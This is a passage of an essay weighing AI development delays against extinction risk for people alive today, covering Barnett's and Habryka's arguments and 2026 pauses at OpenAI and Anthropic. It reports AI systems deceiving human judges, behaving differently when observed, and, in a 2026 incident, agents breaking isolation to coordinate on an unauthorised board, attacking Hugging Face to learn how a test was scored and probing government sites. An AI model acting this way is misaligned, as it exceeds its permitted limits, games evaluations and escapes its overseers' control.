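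The $78,000 is probably too high, since AI wouldn't prevent every death and most of the people who die in a given year are old. Even a tenth of that figure would make delay several times as expensive as the whole programme. People who care only about the living should therefore begin with safety measures that cost money, and accept delay when money can't buy the same protection. Some protection may require delay, because developers can spend a billion dollars on researchers and still have to wait a year to learn how a system behaves after a year of testing.

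In his two test cases, Barnett accepts a year's delay that gains ten points but refuses a decade's delay that gains one, or a tenth of a point a year. These verdicts are compatible with almost any view about a delay that gains half a point or two points a year, which is where much of the disagreement lies. He also says that nearly a billion people would die during the decade, but even the projection that allows for an ageing population gives only about 685 million, so he makes the delay look somewhat worse than it is.

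### A percentage point for every year

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Habryka objected to the view that people should slow AI down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. He argued that this policy, if followed consistently, "would more likely than not cause humanity's extinction within 100 years", because people would be accepting at least a 1% chance of death every year in return for speed.

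The arithmetic is right. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of extinction passes 50% after 69 years. At 0.8% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is still about 55%.

Whether anyone would run such a risk every year depends on how the danger arises. Suppose companies release a more powerful system each year, every release has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and making any one release safe would delay all later ones by a year. A person who accepts a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point will refuse every delay, and humanity will probably be extinct within a century.

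But if the danger comes from a single launch, she takes the gamble only once. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls by half a percentage point for each year of waiting. She launches now and accepts the 10% risk, which may be reckless but is far below 63%. Another participant in the discussion replied similarly that, after advanced AI, he didn't expect people to face many more choices between the survival of humanity and much longer lives for themselves.

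Success would also lower the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay. If the first superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, the living would lose very little by delaying the next system for a year. They should then agree to the delay if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even a 0.07% risk every year for a century would add up to only about 7%.

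Habryka's argument is strongest against a long series of dangerous systems, none of which does much to lower death rates. Waiting would then still mean many deaths, and the gambles would continue. Most of the people killed by the 70th gamble would not yet have been born when the first was taken, so someone who counts only people alive today could accept that outcome as a worthwhile tradeoff. But each later generation would follow the same rule and run the same risk. Gardiner's tyranny of the contemporary describes the same pattern for pollution rather than extinction.

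Habryka said that if he ignored future people, he would favour a different mix of policies, probably still including some slowdown, though less forcefully. The other participant thought the choice of exchange rate mattered even less in practice. Given his view of the risks, he thought that demanding a point a year would still justify delaying AI far beyond human ability for about ten years, especially if weaker AI under human control could reduce deaths in the meantime. He thought there was about a 7% chance that society would do even as much as this rule recommends.

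If he is right, people who disagree about future generations can agree on almost every precaution that governments are likely to take soon, but not on pauses lasting several decades. He may be too pessimistic about the risks, though, and someone who thinks a year's delay reduces the risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point has no reason to accept his conclusion.

### Whether safety comes from waiting or from use

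Barnett expects delay to improve safety very little, because he thinks AI will become safer through use, as aeroplanes and lifts did. Language models have already become better at doing what users want and staying within their safety guidelines, and Barnett sees no evidence that this good behaviour is an act.

This is good evidence about failures that people survive. Investigators can examine a crashed aeroplane and change the next one. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the design. Engineers can still learn a great deal from using weaker systems, as long as those systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

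An AI's good behaviour in familiar conditions can be misleading. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. It seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the right. Another AI used a trick of camera position to convince human judges that a robot hand was doing its task. Systems have also behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty. None of these AIs was dangerous, because people could shut them down. But the examples give the worry about deception more support than the bare logical possibility that Barnett allows.

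These faults don't show that waiting would help. Researchers found all of them by building systems and testing them, and a ban on building might leave less to study. A useful delay would stop companies from making AI more capable while researchers kept testing existing systems, which is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late. A pause could also go wrong in the ways he lists.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

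In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly exceeded their developers' limits. The most serious known case began in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

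UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, citing Euronews, reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into American and Australian government websites. The Associated Press (September 2026) used the milder word "probed" in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. OpenAI paused the training and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

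These incidents support both sides. They show that developers could not reliably confine their own systems, which is a reason not to build stronger ones yet. But they also fit Barnett's account of how technology becomes safer, since the companies learned about the faults by running the agents, and nobody reported any deaths. The incidents do count against the idea that companies can learn from use without ever stopping, because OpenAI decided that it had to halt training before it could add the protection it wanted.

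Amodei, who had asked in September for "an extra year or two", announced a delay at Anthropic on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

The delay is at least six weeks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using it. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make them harder to steal. It has dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and is replacing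 outside suppliers' software with its own. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay, and that he will extend it if progress by January isn't good enough.

This is the most detailed account so far of what a pause can achieve, but it comes from the company and lists the work done without showing how much that work reduced the danger. Fixing 18,000 weaknesses should make it harder for thieves to steal a model and perhaps for a model to escape, but it doesn't give the model better aims. Anthropic might also have done some of this work without a pause.

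If the whole industry stopped for six weeks and safe AI arrived six weeks later as a result, about 7 million people would die in the extra time. The risk of extinction would have to fall by about 0.09 percentage points to offset those deaths. Anthropic's delay should lead to far fewer deaths, because its competitors are still working and, as Amodei acknowledges, smaller research projects inside the company are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. For the same reasons, the delay also gives the world less time to prepare.

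A six-week pause is also short given the speed of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. To gain one of Amodei's extra years, the whole industry would need nearly nine such pauses, without making up the lost time between them.

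Voluntary pauses are unlikely to add up to that much. UA.News reports that competitors who agree to slow down together might be breaking antitrust laws, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, which would reduce his company's sales. Amodei wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. Regulators would set capability levels, and companies would need suitable safeguards to train or release a model beyond them.

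Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, answered Amodei within hours with a similar idea. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. To move up a level, a company would have to show that it could control the risks of that level, starting with showing that people can see and understand what a model is doing. They left open what part governments would play and what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

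Both proposals tie the length of a delay to evidence of safety. For the living, this is better than a fixed pause, because they would lose less time if safety turned out to be easy and be better protected if it turned out to be hard. But it requires measuring both ability and safety. OpenAI suggests tracking ability by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate this in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

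### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows how much a year of delay lowers the risk of extinction, and no experiment can measure that risk directly, because extinction can happen only once. People disagree about it mostly because they start from different beliefs about how AI will behave. Barnett expects a small risk that delay would hardly change, while Habryka thinks launching superintelligence would more likely than not kill everyone.

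Researchers could measure how quickly safety work can improve an existing model. They might record how often the model steps outside its instructions in thousands of difficult tests, spend six months on safety work, and then run new tests of the same difficulty, since the model could learn to pass the old ones. The rate might fall from 10% to 1%, for example. This would be better evidence than a count of staff transfers, but it would still not give a number for extinction risk, because a superintelligence might notice that it was being tested.

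We also don't know how soon AI would lower death rates. Jones assumes in his model that AI halves them, and Bostrom's 1,400 years is also an assumption. Amodei, whose company sells AI, hopes for rapid cures, but this is a forecast.

Barnett's own account of medical progress gives a reason to expect it to take longer. A reader suggested speeding up narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while slowing general AI. Barnett replied that cures need more than clever research. More money for medicine in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as plants that liquefy helium on a large scale. He therefore thinks only general AI, which can do many kinds of work, could defeat cancer or ageing.

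If that is right, superintelligence would also need factories, clinical trials and hospitals before it could deliver cures. People could put many of these in place during a pause. Delaying superintelligence by a year might then delay the cures by only a few months, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the pause would shrink in proportion. If the cures were delayed by three months instead of a year, a reduction of about 0.2 points, instead of 0.8, would justify the pause for people alive now.

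Existing AI could also save lives during a pause. If it prevented a quarter of ordinary deaths, a year's wait would need to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Some people would rather spend the money that goes to AI directly on research into ageing. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant estimated that the AI industry spends around $200 billion a year on research, against less than $10 billion for longevity, and thought the larger sum would do at least as much good if it went directly to medicine. Habryka doubted this because people have been poor at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither had evidence from longevity spending on that scale, because there has never been any.
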